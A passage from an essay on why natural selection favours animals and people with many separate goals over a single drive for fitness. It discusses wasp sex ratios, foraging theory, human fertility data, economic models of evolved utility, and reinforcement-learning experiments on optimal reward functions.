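Females also rely on cues when they respond to other females. In two species, females placed in a fig with companions that could not produce offspring still laid more sons, although no other female's sons would compete with theirs. *Ceratosolen galili* females make a similar mistake when they share a fig with females of another species. *Information constraints and the precision of adaptation* (2004) reports that *Nasonia* females respond mainly to eggs that others have laid, and less to the other females themselves. In *Facultative sex ratio adjustment in natural populations of wasps*, Burton-Chellew, Koevoets and colleagues used genetic markers to identify each mother's offspring in the wild. A female's sex ratio varied with her share of the eggs on a particular pupa. The number of mothers that had used the patch had no direct effect, and neither did mating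 with a relative, although both should matter in theory.

A close fit therefore says little about whether an animal represents fitness, since a short rule can produce one in the usual conditions.

### When a bird should leave a patch

Foraging tells much the same story. The marginal value theorem, the rule for leaving a patch of food when its yield drops to the average available elsewhere, also predicts how long an animal should stay. Let g(t) be the food it has collected after t seconds in a patch, and let T be the travel time between patches. Its average intake is g(t)/(t + T), which is highest when

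g′(t) = g(t)/(t + T).

Suppose an animal collects half of a patch's food in the first four seconds and the rest ever more slowly, so that the share collected after t seconds is t/(t + 4). If travel between patches takes T seconds, the best stay is √(4T) seconds. The animal should stay for 6 seconds when travel takes 9 seconds and for 12 when it takes 36, so quadrupling the travel time doubles the stay.

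Richard Cowie tested the theorem in 1977 with six great tits in an aviary. He hid pieces of mealworm in pots of sawdust on artificial trees, and simulated longer travel times by covering the pots with lids that were harder to remove. The birds stayed longer at each pot when the lids were hard to remove, and their times came close to the prediction once Cowie accounted for the energy the birds spent travelling and searching. Peter Nonacs reviewed the wider literature in 2001 and found that animals often stay in patches longer than the theorem predicts. Staying longer may not be a mistake, because moving between patches can expose an animal to predators, and a model that counts only food omits that risk.

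A tit will come close to the best length of stay in a patch if it leaves whenever its rate of finding food there falls below its recent average, with travel time included in the average. It can follow this rule without representing the theorem or its own survival.

### People who could have more children

In the demographic transition, a society moves from high birth and death rates to low ones. Women worldwide had about five children each in the 1950s and now have slightly more than two. In South Korea the figure is below one. Daniel Vining argued in 1986 that the people best able to afford large families often had small ones, and that this was the central problem for any theory of humans as fitness-maximizers.

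But small families could still maximize fitness. The ornithologist David Lack explained in the 1940s why birds often lay fewer eggs than they could. Chicks in an overcrowded nest get less food, so a larger clutch may leave fewer survivors. Perhaps modern parents similarly have fewer children so that each gets more education and money. If so, couples with few children should have more grandchildren, or more great-grandchildren, than couples with many.

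In 1995, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues used interviews with 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, to test whether men with moderately sized families had the most grandchildren, as they expected. They found part of the expected trade-off, since men with more children had children with less education and lower incomes. But the trade-off wasn't nearly strong enough to offset the larger number of children, and the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren.

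The advantages of coming from a small family might take more than two generations to show, so Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson followed about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929 and their descendants over four generations. They reported in 2012 that people who had fewer children had better-educated and better-off descendants, especially if the family was already prosperous. These descendants did not have more children, so they did not make up for the smaller number of children their ancestors had.

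Defenders of maximization can argue that four generations of peace and growth are the wrong test, because rich lineages might survive a famine or war that wiped out poor ones. The Swedish data can't rule this out. But having two children instead of four halves the next generation, and wealth would have to be extremely protective in rare disasters to make up for that every time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that most people pass up the chance to donate sperm or eggs, although donating could give them additional offspring they wouldn't have to raise.

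Some of the older links between what people pursue and their fitness survive. Daniel Nettle and Thomas Pollet found in 2008 that British men with higher incomes had more children, mainly because fewer were childless. A man in a modern country can still raise his fitness by pursuing income and a partner, even though the couple will probably stop at two children.

### Selection has not stopped

Selection still acts on people when fertility is low, as long as genes contribute to differences in how many children they have. In 2015, Felix Tropf and colleagues used data on women in Britain and the Netherlands to estimate that common genetic variants account for about 10% of the variation in how many children women have and 15% of the variation in when they have their first.

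Researchers have also detected change over time. On Île aux Coudres, an island in Quebec, the average age at which women had their first child fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues concluded in 2011 that part of this drop was a genetic response to selection for having children earlier. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues reported that genetic variants associated with longer education had become rarer among 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. A combined score for these variants fell by about a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. People with more of the variants had fewer children and had them later, even after accounting for how much schooling they had.

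These changes are slow compared with the social changes that caused them. Jonathan Beauchamp estimated in 2016 that selection in the United States was reducing people's genetic tendency towards education by about six weeks of schooling per generation, while actual schooling had risen by years. The results also give little reason to expect selection to produce people who want as many descendants as possible. Selection favours anything that leads to more births, such as having a first child earlier, whether or not people care about their genetic legacy.

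### More than eight billion people

Humans can also be seen as a great success. They spread from Africa to every continent and now number more than eight billion. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that humans together weigh almost nine times as much as all wild mammals. Most people still want sex, children and a long life, and most have at least one child. Some people in debates about AI count this as a case of successful alignment.

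Human population growth contradicts an exaggerated version of the argument, that substitutes for fitness stop working as soon as the environment changes. People went on reproducing through the enormous changes of farming and cities. Much of the later growth came from keeping children alive with clean water, vaccines and better food. Parents wanted their children to live, and in this case new technology served that old goal and also increased the number of descendants.

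A large population is weak evidence that its members maximize fitness. Fitness is a comparison between designs within a population, and a population can grow quickly while nearly everybody in it has fewer children than they could. There are more than 20 billion chickens, and nobody thinks they plan to have descendants. Human population growth is also slowing. It was about 2% a year in the 1960s and is now less than 1%, and the United Nations expects the population to peak in the 2080s. People have gained far more control over reproduction since the 1960s, and on average they have used it to have fewer children.

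### Choices that run in a circle

An animal that falls short of maximum fitness may still pursue a single goal. Only its choices among several options can show that it has no single goal. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, its choices are intransitive, and no fixed set of scores for the three options can explain them.

In 1994, Sharoni Shafir looked for circular preferences in honeybees by offering them pairs of artificial flowers that differed in depth and amount of nectar. Some bees did show them. Shafir proposed that a bee compares two flowers feature by feature, without giving each flower a value of its own. If a bee overlooks small differences in depth, it can choose the slightly deeper flower with more nectar several times in a row, then reject the last flower in favour of the first because the difference in depth between those two is large.

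Thomas Waite reported something similar in 2001 with gray jays, which store food for the winter. The birds could take one raisin from near the entrance of a tunnel, two from farther in, or three from farther still. They preferred one raisin to two, and two to three, but they did not prefer one to three. They should have if each option had a fixed value that accounted for the danger of entering the tunnel.

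Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer replied in 2007 that an animal that maximizes its fitness perfectly can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They modelled an animal that chooses between feeding options with different amounts of food and different risks from predators, and that will face the same options again later. The value of an option depends on what else is available. A bird can feed at a safe but poor site if it can switch to a rich, dangerous one nearby when it is close to starving. If the only alternative is another poor site, the same choice could kill it. Choosing A when B is the alternative is therefore different from choosing A when C is the alternative, because the bird can expect a different future in each case.

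The reply shows that circular choices don't prove irrationality, but showing that Shafir's bees or Waite's jays were maximizing fitness would still require evidence that the animals treated the options in front of them as a guide to the future.

Hunger can also make an animal's choices look inconsistent. In 2004, Cynthia Schuck-Paim, Lorena Pompilio and Alex Kacelnik found that starlings' preference between two food sources seemed to change when a third, worse one was present. But the third source also changed how much the birds had eaten, and food is worth more to a hungry bird. When the experimenters equalized the birds' food intake, the effect disappeared.

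The human fertility data can't show whether people have a single goal. Generation after generation, the Swedish families had fewer descendants and gained social position, as one would expect if they consistently valued position above family size. But people with several goals and no fixed way of weighing them could produce the same averages. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to test whether the same people give up more income for a child in one setting than in another, even though their values haven't changed.

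## Why limited knowledge favours many goals over one

Some psychologists and economists defend the bounded-agent explanation of messiness. They argue that an animal that cared only about its descendants would not do well, because it knows too little about what will affect them, so selection favours animals with many separate goals.

### The case against a general fitness-seeker

In *Origins of domain specificity*, Cosmides and Tooby (1994) argue that a mind containing only general-purpose mechanisms could not have kept our ancestors alive. They imagine a hunter-gatherer with such a mind, who has to learn from experience how to reproduce.

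Learning by trial and error requires a way to tell success from failure, and what counts as success differs from one activity to another. If the hunter-gatherer works out that sex leads to children, it would still be a mistake to have sex at every opportunity, because inbred children tend to be less healthy. If he then learns to avoid sex with relatives, it would be a mistake to avoid relatives altogether, because helping them can spread his genes. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that no general sign of error correlates with fitness, so the mind needs a separate mechanism for each kind of problem that has its own standard of success.

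Many effects on fitness also take generations to appear. A woman deciding whether to help her brother cannot see how her choice will change the number of copies of her genes, and she can't safely rely on her family's advice. Suppose that helping would cost her 3 units of fitness and give her brother 4. A tendency to help a full brother spreads only if the cost is less than half the benefit, so her genes do better if she refuses. But her brother's genes do better if he persuades her to help, because he gains 4 and loses only half of her 3. Their mother is equally related to both, so her genes do better whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Selection has therefore given the people most likely to teach the woman a reason to teach her the wrong rule. Selection can produce the right tendency without teaching, because designs spread according to their actual results over millions of lives. This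 is how people can be wary of snakes without having seen anyone die of a bite.

A mind with no built-in sense of what is relevant can also run out of time, because it has to consider every plan it can describe, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion plans. A mind that checked a million of them every second would need almost three hours, which is too long to decide how to escape a lion.

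### Separate mechanisms or separate facts

In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis* (1998), the philosopher Richard Samuels replies that "general-purpose" can describe a mechanism that works on problems of every kind, or one that also starts out knowing nothing about any of them. All three arguments count only against a mind that starts out blank. Samuels describes an alternative, the "library model", in which a general reasoning mechanism uses a large inherited stock of facts about particular subjects. Such a mind could be born knowing that sex with a sibling is a mistake, and even knowing the rule for helping kin. It could also use its knowledge to decide which plans to ignore, so it would not have to search through billions of them.

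It is hard to distinguish experimentally between a library of knowledge and a set of separate mechanisms. Samuels discusses tests of whether somebody understands that another person can hold a false belief. Autistic adolescents and adults had considerable difficulty with these tests, even if their general intelligence was normal. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually lowers general intelligence, routinely passed. Damage in autistic people to either a separate mechanism for understanding minds or a store of knowledge about minds would produce these results.

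Another philosopher, David Buller, responds to a joke by Cosmides and Tooby in *Evolutionary Psychology: A Critique*, a revision of an essay from 2000. They had written that a woman who chose her mate by her taste in food would end up with a very strange mate. Buller answers that they confuse a solution with the mechanism that produces it. A girl who learns by copying might see her parents pick plump, juicy peaches and do the same. When she later wanted a husband, she would copy how other women chose theirs rather than look for a plump, juicy man, so the same mechanism would have given her a different solution to each problem.

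Buller accepts that adult brains contain specialized structures, but argues that they come mostly from development. Infants attend to any pattern of three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, and show no preference for a real face. Experience then turns this slight bias into an adult's skill at recognizing faces. On this view, the adaptation is the brain's ability to specialize, just as the immune system's adaptation is its ability to make antibodies rather than any particular antibody.

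Copying can't be the whole answer, and Buller offers it only as an illustration. The girl must already want food and a husband, and the woman with the demanding brother would do badly by following her mother's advice. The three arguments do establish that an animal needs information it could not gather in one lifetime, but Samuels and Buller are still right that they don't establish a separate mechanism for every problem.

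That still doesn't explain why animals have many goals, because an animal could carry the information as beliefs. For example, it could desire only descendants and be born believing that sex with a sibling produces sickly children. To explain real animals, we need to know why selection would build the information into their desires rather than their beliefs.

### An estimate of fitness inside the organism

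By contrast, *Extensive fitness and human cooperation* (van Hateren, 2015) proposes that organisms do carry an estimate of their own fitness. The estimate is spread throughout the organism's physiology, rather than stored as a number in one place, and draws on indicators such as nutrients, threats and the state of the body. The organism varies its behaviour more when the estimate is low and mostly carries on as before when it is high. It therefore leaves bad situations quickly and good ones slowly, so it tends to end up where its estimated fitness is high.

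In van Hateren's simulations, populations that adjusted their variability in this way outcompeted those with a fixed amount. According to the theory, selection also pushes the estimate towards the organism's true fitness, as far as the resources needed for estimation allow. If this is right, organisms have something like a single goal after all, even though no part of them represents it explicitly.

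The theory still faces the problem of limited knowledge. The estimate is only as good as its indicators, which are cues of the same kind as sweetness or a shared childhood. The simulations also place heredity, behaviour and environment along a single line, so there is only one thing to change, whereas a real animal has to decide what to change. Van Hateren accepts that it would have to weigh how each indicator relates to each kind of behaviour. The process covers only behaviour whose consequences the organism cannot foresee, while routines that already work run automatically. This sounds more like a general restlessness when things are going badly than a goal that could overrule hunger or fear.

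### Why selection would build in a taste

In *Information, evolution and utility* (2006), the economists Samuelson and Swinkels give a reason for building information into wants. They model an agent that must accept or reject an opportunity, such as a chance to eat. The agent succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, where success means something like surviving long enough to reproduce. It does not know p or q, but it receives imperfect signals of both and forms an estimate, d, of the difference between them.

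Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. Accepting may also bring a utility of its own, y, such as the pleasure of eating. The agent does whatever has the highest expected utility, so it accepts if

y + d > 0.

If y is 0, the agent eats only because it thinks eating will help it reproduce. If y is positive, it also likes eating.

Let D be the true difference, p − q. Selection favours the y that leads to success most often, and Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this y satisfies

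E[D | d = −y] = 0.

The agent should be undecided exactly when its signals, read correctly, imply that accepting and rejecting are equally good. An agent that processes its information flawlessly already meets this condition with y = 0. The best design for it is to care only about descendants, and any liking for food would make its choices worse.

An animal with poor eyesight can still process what it sees flawlessly, and so do best with y = 0, if it knows exactly how far to trust its eyes. But if it trusts them too much or too little, y = 0 is best only if its errors happen to cancel out at the point where it is undecided. Samuelson and Swinkels show that almost any small change in the environment would upset this coincidence.

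In the model, selection cannot fully correct how the agent processes information, because the agent must use the same rule to turn every signal into a probability. Real animals surely use more than one rule, as Samuelson and Swinkels admit, but they argue that no animal could have a separate rule for every situation it meets.

Tastes are much easier for evolution to adjust than inborn knowledge. Some individuals like carrots a little more than others, and those whose taste serves them best leave more descendants, however complicated the connection between carrots and descendants. Producing a brain with inborn knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does would take vastly more trial and error. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that a description of basic grammar fits into a couple of dozen pages, while a summary of what scientists know about nutrition would take thousands and would probably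 still guide us less well than our tastes do.

The model also helps explain which goals an animal has. A taste is useful only where it makes up for something the animal doesn't understand. If an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to sex, it does not need to like courtship as well. Moths presumably can't work out that flying towards a light will lead them to other moths, so they need an urge to fly towards it.

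### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how the best y depends on knowledge. Suppose an animal often has the opportunity to eat something, and the true gain D from eating varies between occasions, following a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and variance 0.04. On average, eating raises the animal's chance of success by 10 percentage points, but it does harm in about 31% of cases. The animal's estimate d equals the true gain plus random noise with mean 0 and variance v, and the animal treats d as if it were the true gain.

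If an estimate is unusually low, some of that is probably noise, so the true gain is likely to be closer to the average. For normal distributions, the correction is

E[D | d] = 0.1 + (0.04/(0.04 + v)) × (d − 0.1).

The best y makes this expression zero when d = −y, which gives

y = (v × 0.1)/0.04.

The last two columns of the table give the average gain in the chance of success, in percentage points, compared with never eating.

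| Noise variance | Best y | Gain if the animal cares only about descendants | Gain with the best y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13.96 | 13.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 13.18 | 13.22 |
| 0.04 | 0.1 | 11.68 | 12.00 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | 9.36 | 10.59 |

With a noise variance of 0.04, the animal should enjoy eating as much as it values an extra 10 percentage points of success, and with less noise it should enjoy eating less. With a noise variance of 0.16, an animal that cares only about its descendants gains 9.36 points, less than the 10 it would gain from a reflex that made it eat every time.

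When knowledge is good, with a noise variance of 0.01, having a taste gives an advantage of only 0.04 points. A large population might still evolve the taste, since selection in fig wasps can remove even small disadvantages when conditions are constant.

In this example, the taste substitutes for a belief. An animal that knew how noisy its estimates were, and how good food usually is, could correct each estimate and eat on exactly the same occasions with y = 0. An animal's ordinary behaviour therefore can't show whether it likes eating or has sound inborn beliefs about eating. Convincing evidence that a particular food is useless could distinguish the two, because it would change a belief but not a taste. People still enjoy artificial sweeteners that they know contain hardly any calories, as one would expect if they have a taste.

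### Why the average error doesn't matter

Samuelson and Swinkels show that a taste need not correct the agent's average error. Suppose the true gain averages 0.05 + 0.5d when the estimate is d, and a typical estimate is 0.3. The true gain is then typically 0.2, so the agent usually overrates the food. Yet the best y is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which makes the agent even keener to eat.

Overrating good food does no harm, because the agent should eat it anyway. A taste changes the agent's choice only when the agent is nearly undecided, and in those cases this agent underrates the food. If its estimates became less informative, so that the true gain averaged 0.05 + 0.1d, the best y would rise to 0.5. At the extreme, the urge leaves almost no room for judgement. People can decide not to blink, for example, but only for a few seconds.

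Similar logic applies to fear. Suppose each visit to a swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite, and visitors otherwise notice nothing wrong. Suppose also that a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 of those who eat it and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is twice as dangerous per attempt, but survivors usually learn to stop eating it. Somebody who visits the swamp 1,000 times gets no warning and has a 63% chance of dying there. A fear of snakes that persists even after somebody says the swamp is safe is therefore more useful than an equally persistent fear of mushrooms. Samuelson and Swinkels offer this as one reason many people fear snakes but few fear mushrooms.

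### The steak on the table

An agent with a constant y is still crisp, because it always trades descendants off against food at the same rate. Messiness arises because agents make different mistakes in different settings, so no single y is best in all of them.

Samuelson and Swinkels compare a steak within reach with one that someone would have to hunt for. The dangers of hunting change quickly, but a hunter can learn about them. Learning whether one can safely skip a meal is much harder, because years of plenty are a poor guide to whether there will be a famine next year. People's beliefs should therefore have more influence on whether they hunt than on whether they eat what is in front of them. A strong taste for steak would lead people to go on hunts that they rightly think are too dangerous, and a weak one would let them leave food they may need.

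The answer in the model is to make an uneaten steak unpleasant to look at. Let z be the utility of leaving a steak that is in view, so that a person with a steak in front of them eats it if

y + d > z.

In one example, the best values are y = 1/8 and z = −1/4. The pull towards accepting is then 1/8 (0.125) for a steak that has to be hunted and 3/8 (0.375) for one on the table. Someone who thinks accepting either steak would lower their chance of success by 0.2 won't go hunting, since 0.125 − 0.2 is negative, but will eat the steak on the table, since 0.375 − 0.2 is positive.

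Economists call such preferences choice-set dependent, because how much somebody likes one option depends on which others are present. They produce a familiar inner conflict. People who would easily leave cashews in the pantry find them hard to resist in a bowl. A dieter may avoid a steakhouse even if she is certain she would order the salad, because sitting near a steak without eating it is unpleasant. In this model, such temptation is the best available design for the environment in which it evolved, though many people would see it as a defect caused by the difference between modern and ancestral life.

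One could still describe the dieter as maximizing a fixed utility function by adding "seeing an uneaten steak" to the things she dislikes. This works well enough for one food in two settings. But if every setting needs its own correction, the utility function becomes about as long as a list of her behaviours and no longer explains them. By that standard, selection can favour messy agency even in a population that has reached its optimum.

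Samuelson and Swinkels show that such preferences could be optimal, not that real ones are. They did not measure how well ancestral people could judge a hunt or a famine, and which preferences are optimal depends on such details. In most of their examples, the agent needs a stronger push where its information is worse, but in one case it needs a push only where its information is better.

### Combining inherited and local information

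Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, address the same question with a different model, a principal-agent problem in which one party sets the goals and another, who knows different things, acts. "Nature" sets the goals, as a metaphor for the spread of whichever heritable utility function leaves the most offspring.

Nature's information, s, covers whatever has stayed constant over evolutionary time, such as the fact that fatty food supplies energy. The individual's information, t, covers local conditions, such as where the prey is today. The best action depends on both s and t, but neither fully reveals the state of the world, which determines how many offspring an action will produce. Rayo and Robson consider four scenarios, which differ in whether the individual also knows s and whether its utility function can change with t.

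| | Utility can change with local conditions | Utility cannot change with local conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Individual knows s and t | Either a pure fitness goal or a fixed response to each situation works | A pure fitness goal works |
| Individual knows only t | An automaton works, with a built-in response to each situation | The individual needs other goals besides offspring |

Rayo and Robson think it is unrealistic to assume that individuals know s. Nobody is born knowing that the match between two parents' immune systems affects their children's health, though people may find that a compatible partner smells good. They also reject the automaton because it would need an immense list of responses, whereas people draw conclusions from what they see and adapt. They therefore consider the bottom right scenario the most realistic for humans.

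Their main result concerns a simple utility function, the number of offspring plus a term that depends on the individual's actions and on s. Under certain conditions, such as diminishing returns to each action, an individual that knows only t and maximizes this function will choose exactly what it would choose if it also knew s and cared only about offspring. If it cares only about offspring but doesn't know s, it will almost always choose something worse. The result is stronger than that of Samuelson and Swinkels, whose agents generally reach only the best available compromise.

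Their simplest case has a formula. Suppose an animal has to decide how much food, x, to store for the winter, and its fitness falls with the square of the difference between x and the amount it will turn out to need. Let λ be the precision of the inherited information as a share of the total precision of both kinds. The best choice is

x = λs + (1 − λ)t,

and the animal will make this choice if it maximizes

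offspring − (λ/(1 − λ)) × (x − s)².

The second term is a dislike of straying from what worked for the animal's ancestors. Suppose past winters required 10 kilograms and the animal's own observations point to 20. If both kinds of information are equally precise, the dislike has a weight of 1 and the animal should store 15. If the inherited information is nine times as precise, the weight is 9 and it should store 11. If its own observations were perfect, the weight would be 0, and it could care about offspring alone.

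One objection is that this utility function includes offspring, which few animals seem to want as such. Rayo and Robson point out that the function can be written without offspring. Since their number depends on the animal's actions and the state of the world, the function can use those two things instead.

Hikers on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic illustrate the model. They worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many of them. But hikers often have good reasons to cross a river and seldom have one to approach a large animal with fangs, so their inherited fear leaves much less room for judgement about bears than about rivers. This anecdote does not test the model, but it suggests a testable prediction. The strength of a desire or fear should depend on how badly individuals could judge the matter for themselves,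 as well as on how much it affected fitness.

Rayo and Robson make this their main claim in a version revised in 2014, and use it to help explain the demographic transition. The individuals in the model value some things besides offspring, so they will give up some expected offspring to get more of those things. Doing so corrected for ignorance in the environment where those values evolved and led to more offspring in the end, but it may just lead to fewer in an environment with contraception.

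### Why not inherit the behaviour itself?

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, explains why selection gives creatures goals even though inherited information is valuable. If selection specified behaviour directly, that behaviour would fail in new conditions. The model is a two-armed bandit, a problem in which someone chooses repeatedly between two options with unknown odds. If the odds change, a creature that inherited a choice of option is stuck with it, while one that inherited values for the outcomes, such as different foods, can try both options and settle on the better one.

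Robson proves that this works for any odds if the values come from the rate at which each outcome produces expected offspring. The creature can follow a simple rule and needs no beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves the converse, that any rule that does best for all possible odds must behave as though it used these values. This favours consistency, because a creature that copes well with every such gamble may want many things but has to trade them off at fixed rates.

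Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, explain that an animal should not just count its offspring and learn from the result, because it has too few offspring to learn much from them. Suppose option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one with probability 2/3. An animal that tries each option once and then sticks with whichever produced more offspring, choosing at random after a tie, will pick B, the worse option, a third of the time.

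The effect of these mistakes compounds over generations. A creature with an inborn preference for A has 5/3 offspring on average, while one that experiments has 14/9 after it settles on an option. If nothing else limited their numbers, the line with the inborn preference would be about twice as large as the other after ten generations. More offspring to learn from would help, but even after ten trials of each option the experimenter would choose wrongly more than 6% of the time. A creature can eat thousands of meals in its life, so it can learn far more reliably where to find food that it already likes.

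In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, the philosopher Jack Vromen doubts that this tells us how goals evolved. Robson shows that one imaginary creature would beat another, but he gives no evidence that either existed, that our ancestors faced problems like the two-armed bandit, or that they ever competed with automatons.

Vromen also argues that Robson's rule is more complicated than it looks. The creature needs a good memory, because it has to alternate between the options, keep a running total of the difference in utility, and commit to one once the total passes a threshold. A creature with the same utility function but a poor memory might stay with an option when the last result was satisfying and switch when it was not, and it could go on switching forever. Vromen concludes that Robson has really shown the advantage of being clever, since the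 utility function ensures success only in a creature that can already use it well.

This criticism is fair as history, and it also matters for the theory, because inherited goals are much more useful to a creature that can learn and plan than to one that can't. Vromen also complains that Robson considers only two kinds of creature, automatons and flexible reasoners whose genes have no influence on how they learn. Evolutionary psychologists, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, favour a third kind, whose learning and reasoning are specialized. Such a creature would be messier than Robson's, because both its mechanisms and its goals would differ from one problem to another.

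### Stronger selection or better knowledge

In the worked example, the best y is 0.1 when the noise variance is 0.04. Stronger selection would bring the animals closer to 0.1 and hold them there more tightly, but it would never move the best value to 0, as better knowledge would. If these models are right, the strength of selection determines how close a creature comes to the best design for its circumstances, while its knowledge helps to determine how clear-cut that design is. A bacterium, a bird and a perfectly informed planner could be under equally strong selection and still have different best designs.

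Knowledge has this effect only if it is present during selection. People have learned a great deal about nutrition and reproduction in the last two centuries, but their tastes evolved before anyone knew any of it. A creature that suddenly becomes much better informed may therefore become more divided, because it now knows how often its inherited goals lead it away from its other aims.

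## What happens when rewards are selected in simulation

Computer scientists have tested similar ideas by searching for the best goals to give a simulated learner. This method is called the optimal reward problem, and *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) set out its basic form.

The method has two levels. On the inner level, an agent lives out a lifetime in a simulated world and learns by trial and error how to collect reward. Its reward function tells it how good each state is. On the outer level, a search tries many reward functions, gives each one to new agents in a range of worlds, and records how much fitness they collect. The optimal reward function is

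r* = the r in R with the highest average F(h),

where R is the set of reward functions on offer, h is the history of one agent's life with reward function r, and F(h) is the fitness it collected.

The agent pursues r and never F. But R includes functions that give reward only for events that add fitness, so the search can choose an agent that pursues nothing else. The winner can't do worse than such an agent, or the search would have picked that agent instead. The experiments can show whether some other goal does better. The searches are close to exhaustive, so if another goal wins, the reason can't be that selection was too weak to find the fitness-based one.

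### Thirst in a world where only food counts

In the first experiment, the world is a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds fitness, one point each time, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, it has a one in ten chance at every step of becoming thirsty again. The food and water are in different corners from one lifetime to the next, so each agent must find its own route during its life of 75,000 steps.

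Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers. The best one was this:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Just fed | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent with this reward function loses an extra 0.04 per step when it is also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents ate too little. The bottom row looks odd because it makes a meal more rewarding for a thirsty agent, but agents are so rarely in those states that the exact numbers may hardly matter.

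An agent could in principle learn that water leads to food, so it isn't obvious why it should need to dislike thirst. The reason lies in how it learns. The agents use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each step, the agent updates the estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × highest Q in the next state].

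Here r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate, and γ (0.99) makes later rewards count slightly less. Each update carries information about a meal back only one step, so an agent needs many trips before its estimates at the water reflect the food in another room. A small penalty for thirst gives it an immediate signal to learn from at the water.

A reward function can also do better partly because of how it affects exploration. Reward functions that gave a positive reward for being fed and zero otherwise did very badly. Singh and colleagues think this is because the agents start with estimates near zero. If most states carry a small negative reward, the actions an agent has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it tries new ones. Subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can change how quickly an agent finds it. The comparison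 with the thirst penalty accounts for this, because the best fitness-based reward function could use negative numbers too.

### Opening boxes before there is any food

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) gives the fullest account of another experiment, in which the search favoured something like play. The grid contains two boxes, in corners that vary between lifetimes. When an agent opens a box, it has one step to eat the food inside before the food escapes. At each step, an open box has a one in ten chance of closing, and once closed it contains food again.

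In one version, agents live for 20,000 steps, but the boxes contain no food for the first 10,000, so nothing an agent does in that time can directly add to its fitness. The search covered 54,000 reward functions that depended on hunger and the state of the boxes. The best one gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.05 in most states but only −0.01 when a box was half-open, so a hungry agent lost the least reward by opening boxes.

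Agents with this reward function spent their early lives running between the boxes and opening them. When food appeared, they already knew how to get to it and could eat at once, while agents with the best fitness-based reward function still had to learn that boxes lead to food. The first group also kept using both boxes, while the second mostly waited beside one. Using both helped because walking between them usually took less time than waiting for a box to close.

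Singh and colleagues connect this to psychologists' findings on curiosity in animals. In 1950, Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats would explore an unfamiliar space before eating. If these animals had learned to enjoy exploring only because it had led to food, their interest should have faded once the food stopped coming, but it did not. The boxes experiment shows how selection could make exploration rewarding from birth. It doesn't show that selection would discover curiosity unaided, because the experimenters let the reward function depend on whether a box was open.

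### A reward that reverses the designer's preferences

Jonathan Sorg extended this work by replacing natural selection with a human designer who wants an agent to achieve something. The designer's objective replaces fitness, and the designer may give the agent any reward function that serves that objective. In one experiment in *The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011), a fish is worth 1 to the designer and a worm is worth 0.04. The agent can easily get worms by staying in one corner and eating them, but to get a fish, it has to carry a worm across the grid without eating it.

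The best reward function depended on how long the agent lived. Agents needed about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, so those with lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps could learn but had too little time left to benefit. For those lifetimes, the best reward function strongly rewarded eating worms and punished eating fish, the opposite of the designer's preferences. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best function rewarded eating fish and punished eating worms, which kept agents from eating their bait on the way. Agents whose reward function matched the designer's preferences benefited from fishing only when lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps.

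The reversal gained the designer little, since the two kinds of agent did almost equally well at lifetimes up to 25,000 steps. The advantage was larger at longer lifetimes, where the best reward function still favored fish, as the designer's did, but also penalized eating worms. The best reward function also depended on how often the agent acted at random. An agent that did so more often was more likely to eat its bait by accident, and it needed a longer life before fishing became worthwhile.

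### How far ahead the agent can plan

If an agent benefits from having goals other than its designer's because its abilities are limited, the benefit should change as the limit is relaxed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by varying how many steps ahead an agent could plan. The agent is a simulated bird in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

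The bird can see the worm, learns how its actions change the world, and picks the action that leads to the most reward within its planning depth. Sometimes the worm is too far away for any plan of that length to reach it. If the bird cares only about worms, all its options then look equally good, and it moves at random. The experimenters therefore let it also care about novelty. Its reward was

b₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b₂ × (1 − 1/c),

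where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. If b₂ is positive, the bird likes doing things it has not done recently, which leads it to explore systematically.

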